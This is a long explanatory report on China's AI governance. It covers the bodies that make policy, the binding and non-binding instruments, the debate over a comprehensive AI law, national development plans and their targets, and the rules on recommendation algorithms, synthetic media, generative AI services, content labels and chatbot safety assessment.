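# China's AI governance model: development goals, algorithm regulation and fairness as equitable access

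## Who makes AI policy in China and with what instruments

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through national development plans, binding rules for algorithms, and state and Party bodies that both promote and regulate the industry. It has no single AI law. General data and cybersecurity laws apply to AI, and ministries have added narrower rules for particular uses. Some of these rules cover recommendation algorithms, which rank or select items, set prices or dispatch orders for users of an online service. Others cover generative AI services, which produce text, images, sound or video for the public. In official documents, fairness mostly means wide access to AI's benefits, and much less often an individual's right not to be discriminated against. Critics argue that the same system enables surveillance and social control.

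### The institutions

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction. In October 2018 its top leadership body, the Politburo, held a study session on AI, where Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and the country's president, called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" and for laws and ethical rules to go with it, according to Shen and Liu's *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*. The paper draws on work for official research projects on AI legislation, so it is partly an insider's account.

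The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans, such as the 2017 AI development plan, and prepares many of the laws that the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, later passes. The full NPC meets once a year, so its Standing Committee does most of the legislative work. AI rules can enter Chinese law through statutes on other subjects. For example, on 25 August 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, presented a revision of the road traffic safety law to the Standing Committee on the State Council's behalf. According to *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (张 and 彭, 2026), a report in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, the draft would forbid platform companies to use algorithms to force or tacitly allow their workers to break traffic rules. It would also allow self-driving cars on the road only after they are tested and registered.

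The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a Party and state body that regulates online content, makes most of the country's AI rules. In *AI Governance in China*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this a centralised single-agency system and contrast it with the more dispersed regulation in the United States and the European Union. The label reflects the CAC's leading role but understates how much other ministries contribute to drafting. Seven bodies, for example, jointly issued the 2023 measures on generative AI.

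One of the seven was the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. It oversees computing infrastructure and data policy, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a March 2026 newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. NDRC officials have also publicly supported a comprehensive AI law during 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy for manufacturing, telecommunications and software. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards behind the AI rules.

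Chinese courts have had to settle AI disputes without an AI statute. A judge cannot refuse a case on the ground that no statute covers it, as 程 (2026) noted in the *Beijing News* commentary *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI cases in 24 articles, which cover matters from face-swapped videos to algorithmic price discrimination (known in China as "big data swindling"), where a company uses customers' data to charge them different prices for the same thing. The opinions also address a practical obstacle to suing a platform, which is that the company holds the evidence. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over data it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the data would count against the party withholding it.

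Provinces and cities can pass their own AI regulations, but a local regulation is invalid if it contradicts a national one (Jernite, Chen and colleagues, *China's AI Policies*). Within that limit, local governments can legislate before the national government does. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine *Outlook* (瞭望), treats local AI legislation as exploratory work for later national rules.

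### The instruments, from most to least binding

The table ranks the main instruments by their legal force over companies. Only laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules belong to the formal hierarchy of national legislation, where lower instruments must conform to higher ones.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | What happens to a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021 | It owes compensation to people it has harmed and faces administrative or, in grave cases, criminal penalties. |
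| Administrative regulation | State Council | Regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025 | Regulators order it to correct the fault and can fine it or suspend its business. |
| Departmental rule | CAC or ministries, often jointly | Interim measures for generative AI services, 2023 | Regulators punish it under the laws above, or warn it and suspend the service. |
| Standard | Standards bodies such as TC260 | Draft guideline on AI ethics, 2020 | Usually no direct penalty follows, but the firm may struggle to prove that it meets a binding rule. |
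| Plan | State Council, with NPC approval for the five-year plans | 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | No penalty follows, but the firm may miss public money and contracts. |
| Enforcement campaign | CAC, police or other regulators | The police operation "Huwang 2025" | It risks inspection and punishment under rules that already exist. |

The difference between a law and a departmental rule matters in court. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article in the prosecutors' newspaper *Procuratorate Daily*, quotes the lawyer Zeng Lin on how this applies to copyright. According to Zeng, a judge may cite the generative AI measures when considering how much care a company should have taken, but cannot use them as the direct legal basis for finding an infringement. The measures are therefore more useful to the regulator than to an injured person. Someone suing over unfair treatment by an algorithm would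 probably also need a statute to rely on.

The same gap affects filing, the procedure by which a provider submits an algorithm or model to the CAC's register. Filing is important to companies but rests largely on departmental rules. Before filing a public generative AI service, the provider tests its training data and outputs in a safety assessment. Wang and colleagues note that filing concentrates on systems that can influence public opinion, whereas the American and European requirements they compare it with apply to high-risk systems. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the legislature to move filing and safety assessment to a higher legal level, so that they carry more authority and regulators can enforce them better. He made the case in an interview with *Legal Daily*, excerpted in English in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective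 legislation* (2026).

Standards are voluntary in principle, but Shen and Liu explain that they can become binding indirectly when a law refers to them or a contract adopts them. China had no mandatory standard for AI governance when Shen and Liu wrote. It now has at least one, on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025.

Plans influence companies indirectly. According to Jernite and colleagues, the 15th Five-Year Plan binds government bodies across the country, and central funds must go first to the tasks it names. Private firms don't have to follow the plan, but they deal with local governments, banks and state investors whose priorities do follow it.

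In an enforcement campaign, regulators inspect and punish one type of conduct for a limited time, without creating new duties. In September 2025, during "Huwang 2025", police found that a supplier of training data for generative models had processed faces and other biometric information without first assessing the effect on personal data. The local police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the violation, as 钟 reported. The Personal Information Protection Law had required that assessment for almost four years.

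### The comprehensive AI law

Proposals for a single AI law predate the current wave of generative models. NPC delegates proposed a law on AI development in 2018, one on the administration of AI applications in 2019 and one on AI governance in 2021. The bodies that received the proposals mostly treated them as subjects for study, according to Shen and Liu. The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2020 also listed AI, blockchain and gene editing as fields whose legal problems deserved research, but scheduled no bill on them. The State Council's 2017 plan had set 2025 as the date for an initial system of AI laws and regulations.

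In May 2023, the State Council announced that it would work towards a draft AI law. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, interpreted this as a sign of more holistic thinking about AI's role in society. Binding rules on generative AI took effect that August, but the AI law did not follow. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao reviewed NPC committees' reports on the bills that delegates had filed in 2025 and found no meaningful news of the AI law.

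China's lack of a unified AI law is partly deliberate. In the *Legal Daily* interview, Zhi described a strategy of regulating urgent and well-understood problems first and writing a unified law once conditions are ripe. On this view, AI poses different risks in a hospital than in a delivery app, and a statute that tried to cover both too early would be too general. Trials in particular industries can then inform national rules. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces that path in autonomous driving and finance, where local pilot projects led to national standards. The drawback is fragmented regulation, which the plural "Law(s)" in the paper's title reflects.

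Official language on AI legislation grew firmer during 2026. In March the chairman of the Standing Committee, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In its annual legislative plan, published on 11 May, the State Council pledged to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. The Standing Committee's own plan, published the same day, was more cautious. In it, the committee asked the responsible bodies to press on with research and drafting, and said it could schedule a review as circumstances allow. *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (李, 2026), the Chinese text of the *Legal Daily* interview, gives the wording of both plans.

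On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, told a news conference that China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, according to the business news outlet Caixin (财新网) in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The law is to draw on China's experience of governing AI so far and supply the main framework for all other AI legislation. Wang also described separate legislation for the shared inputs of AI (data, computing power and algorithms) and for its most important applications, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of a system. Wang's plan outlines a legal system more than a single statute, and it leaves open who would enforce the law and what claims individuals could bring under it.

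Scholars have drafted AI laws of their own. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), and later published a second version. A rival group wrote another draft, available in English as Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases. By 2024 most Chinese legal scholars in the debate favoured a law, but according to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法*, a symposium by 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), there was still considerable dispute over its aims, structure and specific rules.

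The newest draft came from Zhejiang University in October 2026. Scholars told Caixin (财新网, *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026) that it protects users' rights through specific provisions and addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. None of these texts has official standing, and they are useful mainly as a guide to what Chinese lawyers think a law could contain.

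### Two meanings of fairness

Equitable access (*puhui*, 普惠) is the aim that all regions, age groups, firms and countries can use AI and share its benefits. For example, access would become more equitable if a county hospital with no specialist to read lung scans received the same scan-reading software as a large hospital in Shanghai.

An anti-discrimination right allows an individual to bring a claim against unequal treatment on grounds such as sex or ethnicity. For example, a woman has this right if she can obtain a remedy from a court or regulator when an employer's hiring software ranks her below equally qualified men because of her sex.

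Widespread access to AI does not guarantee freedom from discrimination. Every employer in the country could have the same hiring software, and it could still mark women down. A government can also pursue access for the whole population without giving any individual an enforceable right to it. Chinese legal debate includes both ideas. In the *Legal Daily* interview, Zhi called for safeguards against algorithmic discrimination and for AI whose benefits reach everyone. How far official documents reflect both ideas is open to argument and depends on a close reading.

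### The question and the evidence

The central question is whether the texts, the practice and the effects agree. A government may promise access and deliver it, or ban a form of discrimination and seldom punish it. It may also build systems that treat some groups far worse than its published principles would allow. No one kind of evidence can settle all of this, and each has its own weakness:

- Official texts establish what the government has promised or prohibited, but not whether anyone has acted on it.
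- Usage figures count the people and firms that use AI, while revealing little about what they gain from it or how the remaining non-users fare.
- Enforcement records cover only the cases that regulators chose to pursue and publish. Wang and colleagues find that China rarely punishes digital platforms, and a short list of penalties is compatible with good compliance as well as with lenient regulators.
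- Tests of AI models allow researchers to put the same question to several systems, but the results hold for particular versions and particular prompts.
- Statistical studies can detect patterns across many cities or years, although the step from correlation to cause depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot always check.
- Investigations based on leaked files, procurement records or software code can prove that a surveillance system existed and how it worked, but seldom how typical it was.
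- Surveys record what citizens are willing to tell an interviewer, and in a one-party state some of them may keep criticism to themselves.

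## National development plans and their targets

Official plans are the clearest evidence of what China's leaders want AI for. The most important are the State Council's AI development plan of 2017, its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Between the first and the last, the emphasis moved from building an AI industry to using AI throughout the economy and public administration.

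### The 2017 plan

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council called for a national effort because other powers were treating AI as a matter of competitiveness and security, the Chinese economy needed a new source of growth, and AI could improve public services in an ageing society. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

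The plan has three stages, each with a technological goal, targets for the size of the industry, and a commitment on law and ethics.

| Deadline | Technological position | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
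| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Initial system of laws, regulations and ethical norms, and a capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

The plan sets numbers only for its industry targets, such as a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan by 2025. It gives no similar test for whether a legal system is "initially" in place by then. It lists topics for legal research, including civil and criminal liability, privacy and property. It also calls for early safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, because both were already coming into use.

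### AI Plus and its adoption targets

By 2025 China had a large AI industry, and the State Council's AI Plus opinions turned to the use of AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. According to *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

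The opinions do not define the 70% rate or specify what it is a percentage of, so it can't be read as the share of people or firms that will use AI. Their examples of smart terminals include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. A family that replaced an old phone with an AI-powered one might therefore count towards the target even if nobody used its AI functions. The target also combines devices, which spread as people replace old ones, with agents, which people have to choose to use.

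In *Conflicting views*, a sympathetic opinion article in China Daily, Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026) interpret the target as roughly 70% penetration in "key domains of governance, production and everyday services". That is a reasonable guess at the intention, but the opinions do not tie the number to those domains. Until the government publishes a definition, it could declare the target met on several different measures.

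The opinions also include aims for equitable access. The State Council wants AI products to reach rural areas, good health assistants to be available to everyone, and AI in schools to make education more equal. None of these aims has a numerical target or a deadline.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026 (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026). In a DigiChina forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in its 2021 predecessor.

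The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, has three chapters mainly about AI and data. Chapter 12 covers the inputs: computing power, algorithms and data. Chapter 13 covers applications and includes a box of more specific tasks for each AI Plus field, such as using AI to support diagnosis in local clinics and to forecast the output of new energy sources. Chapter 14 covers regulation, including stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security. The plan has several pages on applications but only one clause on "exploring pathways towards general AI".

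AI is a political priority, but the plan sets no binding national target for it. The AI Plus adoption rates are not among the plan's 20 main indicators. The closest indicator is core digital industries' share of the economy, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. This indicator is "anticipatory", meaning that the government tries to create favourable conditions for reaching it. Eight other indicators are "binding", and the government assigns responsibility for them to particular authorities. These include carbon emissions, grain capacity and years of schooling.

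### How a target becomes action

A national goal passes through several levels of government before it affects a company or a hospital. Shanghai is a useful example because the 15th Five-Year Plan names it one of three international centres for science and technology innovation. The plan also supports a cluster of major research facilities in Zhangjiang, part of the city's Pudong district.

Ministries first turn the general goal into tasks for their own sectors. After the 2017 plan, MIIT, the industry ministry, wrote a three-year action plan, also translated by DigiChina, with some concrete metrics for 2020. Ministries did the same after AI Plus. The NDRC and the energy administration set goals for AI in the energy sector by 2027, in a document translated by CSET. A plan for manufacturing includes selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the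 “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

Shanghai, like other provincial-level governments, must fit its development plan to the national one. Under the 15th Five-Year Plan, it submits its plan to the State Council's planning authorities, who check it against the national plan. Provincial-level governments must also guide the plans of the governments below them, and annual plans divide the work by year.

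Since March 2026, a law on national development planning has given this hierarchy statutory force. Zhou Guangquan, deputy director of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, expects the law to curb arbitrary local deviations, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions*. The wording on the national plan's role also became stronger during drafting. According to Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), the first two drafts aimed to "give play to" the plan's strategic guiding role, and the third, from December 2025, aimed to "strengthen" it.

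The officials who run Shanghai and its districts depend on their superiors for promotion. The 15th Five-Year Plan requires every region to report to the Party's Central Committee on its implementation of the plan, and promises a more precise system for assessing officials' performance. Such a system rewards results that superiors can see and count. A new data centre is easy to report, but productivity gains at local firms take years to appear and have many possible causes.

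**State investment.** Public investment in AI is meant to attract private money. A 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had invested in a batch of projects by October 2026, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council also asked for more "patient capital" (money from investors who can wait years for a return) and better ways to share losses and sell stakes. Some large banks were also aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor to the DigiChina forum.

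Governments support AI firms by buying their products as well as by investing in them. The AI Plus opinions call for full use of procurement policy, and the 15th Five-Year Plan promises more government purchases of products developed in China. A city like Shanghai can buy software for its offices, hospitals and schools. Police forces also buy AI systems, and their contracts may influence what suppliers develop next.

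In a pilot zone, a local government tries out uses of AI that other places may later copy. MIIT and provincial governments were jointly developing 18 such zones in November 2026, according to TMTPost's *今年上半年中国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026), which relayed a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The first zone opened in Pudong in 2019. At the end of 2020, the district had about 600 AI companies, and related industries there were worth around 91 billion yuan. These totals don't show how much the zone contributed, because MIIT had chosen a district that was already strong in technology.

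**Subsidised computing.** Training and running AI models takes a lot of computing power, which small firms often struggle to afford. The 15th Five-Year Plan encourages governments to buy computing services and firms to lease capacity, and it promises lower costs for small and medium-sized companies. The state also steers data centres to western China, where land and electricity are relatively cheap, to serve the densely populated east. MIIT put the country's AI computing capacity at more than 2,592 EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) in 2026.

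### Targets and outcomes

By official estimates, China's AI industry passed its targets years early. A research institute under MIIT estimated the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% from 2024, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). That is three times the 2017 plan's target for 2025 and more than its target for 2030. The growth rate implies about 860 billion yuan in 2024, already double the 2025 target. MIIT estimates the industry at more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026.

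Wei Wei, MIIT's science and technology director, told a conference in December 2026 that the number of AI companies had passed 6,600. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) presented the 1.2 trillion yuan figure as news from the same conference, but Caixin had already reported it in October as the total for 2025.

These figures warrant caution. The 2017 targets do not define the "core industry", so a change in what statisticians include could account for part of the growth. The ministry that promotes the industry also measures it. A count of companies gives equal weight to a leading model developer and a small firm that adapts other companies' models. The targets for related industries are even harder to check, because almost any business that uses AI could qualify.

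Size is also a poor measure of technological leadership, which was the plan's main goal. In 2017 the State Council listed core algorithms and high-end chips among China's weaknesses. In December 2026 Wei was still promising to seek breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms. These weaknesses remain after nine years of planning, although American export controls explain part of the difficulty with chips.

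It is too early to judge AI Plus, and the available figures are not directly comparable with its targets. According to Xinhua, more than 30% of major manufacturers used AI by December 2026, and companies shipped over 100 million smart terminals in the first half of the year. The manufacturing figure covers only one sector, and converting shipments into a penetration rate would require the total number of devices or users.

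Whether China met its 2025 goal of an "initial" legal system for AI depends on how much such a system has to contain. China has binding rules for algorithms and generative AI. By August 2026 it also had nearly 200 key AI standards, and several cities were organising ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). But it still has no comprehensive AI law. The industry, by contrast, exceeded its 2025 target threefold.

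### Did the planning work?

Critics argue that the planning system wastes money because local governments chase the same targets. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often without regard to the local power grid or demand. Many organisations also kept their own computing facilities instead of renting capacity from large cloud companies. This left China with scattered small data centres that compete for a limited supply of advanced chips and use them less efficiently than large cloud companies would. Schaefer cited figures from a state-backed think tank showing a cloud utilisation rate of about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States.

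The central government accepts much of this criticism. In the EUCLERA translation, the 15th Five-Year Plan includes measures against "low-efficiency or ineffective investment" and against redundant local plans. It also calls for "orderly development" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer interprets as an attempt to regain central control over where data centres go. The evidence for waste is good, but neither Schaefer nor the plan estimates how much money was lost.

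Defenders of the system reply that the plans signal a direction rather than give orders. Triolo wrote that "high-level guidance" long ago replaced detailed planning in the five-year plans. The 2017 plan lists "market-dominant" among its basic principles and leaves the choice of technology to companies. Defenders accept some duplication as a result of letting many places experiment. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the argument, concluding from interviews with experts that competition among regional clusters for talent and capital had helped AI advance in China. But much of the literature it used dates from before 2020, so its conclusion may not apply to the later rush to build data centres.

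The critics and defenders of the plans are partly describing different audiences. A start-up can ignore a plan, but a mayor has to report on it to the people who decide promotions. The plans can therefore be guidance for companies and close to an order for local officials, who were the ones that overbuilt. The new planning law widens this difference. China Policy's *National Development Planning Law* describes the law as part of a long effort to take back discretion from local governments and ministries, with less weight on policy experimentation. That could reduce duplication but also weaken the local trials that the defenders value.

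It is unclear whether the plans caused the industry's growth. Investment was already booming when the State Council issued its AI plan in 2017. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), an analysis by the plan's translators, describes chatbot start-ups filling investors' schedules and mid-sized technology companies eager to show off self-driving cars. The plan also predates today's large language models, which have since drawn a great deal of investment into AI around the world. The national AI fund equals only about 5% of the core industry's estimated size in 2025.

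Evidence also suggests that repeated planning has not achieved the goal of having companies lead innovation. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that state-run universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States. Companies often fail to turn those breakthroughs into products. The 14th Five-Year Plan called for companies to take the lead, and the 15th repeats the call in a chapter of its own. Murphy takes the repetition as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

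The plans directed officials' attention and public money towards AI, and some of that money went into facilities that nobody needed. The evidence does not establish how large the industry would have become without the plans.

### Governance for development, with security first

The plans treat law mainly as a support for the industry. The 2017 plan, in DigiChina's translation, lists law among its "guarantee measures", alongside tax relief and training. The section's heading calls for laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI", and safety rules for self-driving cars are meant to prepare for the technology's rapid use. The AI Plus opinions cover legislation in the same paragraph as state investment and procurement. In that paragraph, the State Council asks officials to "optimize" filing and safety assessment, which could mean making them stricter, faster or both.

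Khodachek and Leksyutina approve of this approach, which treats governance "not as a constraint on technological progress" but as a condition for AI to benefit society. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, is more critical in the DigiChina forum. She describes law in China as infrastructure for innovation and explains two methods named in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Under "sandbox regulation", the state first changes the rules within a limited area so that a technology such as the driverless taxi can operate at all. Under "trigger-based regulation", it lets companies go ahead and intervenes once a concrete risk appears. Zhang says officials have been similarly tolerant of generative AI. Two drawbacks are that sudden interventions can frighten investors and that some people may be harmed before the regulator acts.

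Security is the main exception to this tolerance. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm, according to a note in CSET's translation, so a reference to AI *anquan* can concern a faulty model or a political threat. The security clause of the AI Plus opinions is mostly about technical faults, including algorithmic bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. More technical documents, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, cover these risks in detail.

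Chapter 51 of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which deals with national security in general, puts political security "at the top of the agenda" and defines it as the security of state power, the political system and ideology. Other parts of the plan give AI a role in national security. The EUCLERA translation lists public security management and the governance of cyberspace among the uses of AI that the state wants to develop.

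The ambition to use AI to maintain social stability goes back to the State Council's 2017 plan, which expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and to play an irreplaceable role. The AI Plus opinions ask officials to allow for trial and error in commercial uses. The Five-Year Plan makes no such allowance where the Party's hold on power is concerned, and calls for stern crackdowns on subversion and infiltration.

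## Rules for algorithms and generative AI

Like its plans, China's binding AI rules are commercially tolerant and politically strict. Five sets of rules took effect between March 2022 and July 2026, each covering a different kind of service or content. Newer rules add to the older ones, so one app can fall under all five.

| Rules | In force since | What they cover | Main demands | Penalties in the rules themselves |
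|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, filter or dispatch for users of an online service | Filing, a way to switch off personalised recommendations, no addictive design | Warning; in grave cases, suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Synthetic media | 10 January 2023 | Generated or altered text, voices, faces, images, video and virtual scenes | Identity checks on users, labels, filing | None of their own; regulators use other laws |
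| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public | Lawful training data, content controls, safety assessment, filing | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service |
| Labels on AI-made content | 1 September 2025 | AI-made text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | A visible label and a hidden one in the file's data | None of their own; regulators use other laws |
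| Human-like companion services | 15 July 2026 | AI that imitates a person and offers continuing emotional interaction | Protection of minors, crisis response, limits on emotional manipulation | Warning; in grave cases, a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

All five rank below national laws. One of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law, now has a clause on AI, added by amendments in force since 1 January 2026. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It creates no new duties for companies or new claims for individuals, and will probably serve mainly as a statutory basis for later rules.

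### Recommendation algorithms

The 2022 rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), apply to short-video feeds, shops' search results and the software that assigns orders to couriers, which is a broader scope than their name implies.

Providers must explain in general terms how their algorithms work. Users can turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a platform has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation and bear any legal liability. The rules also prohibit algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending.

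Besides protecting consumers, platforms must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party term for uplifting content that supports the official line. They must feature such content on front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows. However, they may not manipulate hot-search lists or search results to influence public opinion. Platforms must therefore adjust rankings to favour official values, but may not do so for their own purposes.

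The CAC shared responsibility for the final version with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. That version added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct. Graham Webster, who summarised the changes for DigiChina, attributes the ban to the market regulator's role.

The fines apply only to some breaches, such as failing to file an algorithm or let users turn it off. Regulators must rely on other laws for prohibited content and for breaches of the clauses on prices, workers and older users.

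### Synthetic media and labels

The 2023 rules on synthetic media, officially called "deep synthesis", were a response to face-swapped videos and cloned voices, but they also cover software that writes text. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for companies by the Han Kun lawyers 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), lists short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idols among the services the rules may cover. The filing duty can extend to suppliers, so if a dubbing app licenses its voice-cloning technology from another company, both may have to file.

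Providers of tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to obtain consent from the person whose face or voice they alter. Providers must also label content that could mislead the public about its origin.

The 2025 labelling measures make that duty more precise. A visible label is one people can notice, such as text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. A hidden label is stored in the file's metadata and records that the content is AI-made and which service produced it. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical method. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expected companion services to have to follow it too.

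Platforms that spread content have to check its metadata for the hidden label. For example, when someone posts an AI-generated picture of a flooded street on a video app, the app reads the metadata and, if it finds the label, adds a notice that the picture is AI-made. If it finds no label but detects other signs of AI, it marks the picture as suspected AI content. This second check is important because a screenshot usually loses the original metadata, but it is less reliable, since the app has to infer the picture's origin.

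### Generative AI services and "core socialist values"

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those of foreign companies. They exempt research and tools that an organisation uses only internally. A provider is legally responsible for its service's output as if it had produced the content itself. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop generating and spreading it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the regulator.

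The government softened the measures before issuing them, except on political content. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and omits the separate fines.

Both providers and users must uphold "core socialist values". The Party's official list has twelve of these, among them prosperity, patriotism, equality and the rule of law. None is precise enough to test a chatbot against, so TC260 translated the duty into types of prohibited content. Its current standard appears in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) and lists eight types of content that violate the values:

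- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- content that endangers national security and interests or harms the national image
- incitement of separatism, or content that undermines national unity and social stability
- promotion of terrorism or extremism
- promotion of ethnic hatred
- promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography
- false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

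Many countries restrict terrorist propaganda and some forms of hate speech. The clauses on the socialist system and the national image go much further, because they protect the government from criticism. "Harming the national image" has no obvious limit, and an accurate answer about a famine or a corruption scandal could fall under it, so a cautious company will probably block more than the authorities would punish.

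Equality is one of the twelve values, but it does not appear among the eight types. The standard lists discriminatory content separately.

### Which services must file

A provider has to file its algorithm on the CAC's register only if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from a 2018 regulation by the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which applies it to named types of service such as forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video and live streaming. The regulation also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take a particular action.

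The test has no minimum number of users and no measure of influence. A video feed that selects what millions of people watch clearly meets it. A chatbot is a less obvious case because each user talks to it privately, with no public discussion. Regulators still treat chatbots open to the public as covered, presumably because one model can give similar answers to a very large audience.

Regulators have also applied the test to software with little connection to public debate. The CAC's first published list of filed algorithms, in August 2022, included the one that the delivery company Meituan uses to dispatch couriers. Applying the test this broadly gives the state information about commercially important algorithms, but companies find it hard to predict whether they must file, so filing is the safer choice when they are in doubt.

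A bank's internal credit-scoring model could cost someone a mortgage without meeting the test, while a harmless joke-writing app for the public probably would.

### How a chatbot reaches the market

A company in China that has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot must first complete a safety assessment. The original instructions for this assessment were in TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

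The "T" marks the standard as voluntary, but TC260 wrote it to support filing, so companies can hardly ignore it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Some of the companies that have to meet the thresholds therefore had a say in them.

**Training data.** Before collecting anything, the company checks a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use the source. The term covers 29 risks, including subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. If 60 of 1,000 pages sampled from a web forum fail, for example, the company may not use any of the forum, including the pages with nothing wrong. It repeats the check after collection.

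Training data in each language must come from several sources. A company that uses foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. TC260-003 also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The 2025 requirements have no such clause, although the 5% limit and the filtering rules still exclude much of the same material.

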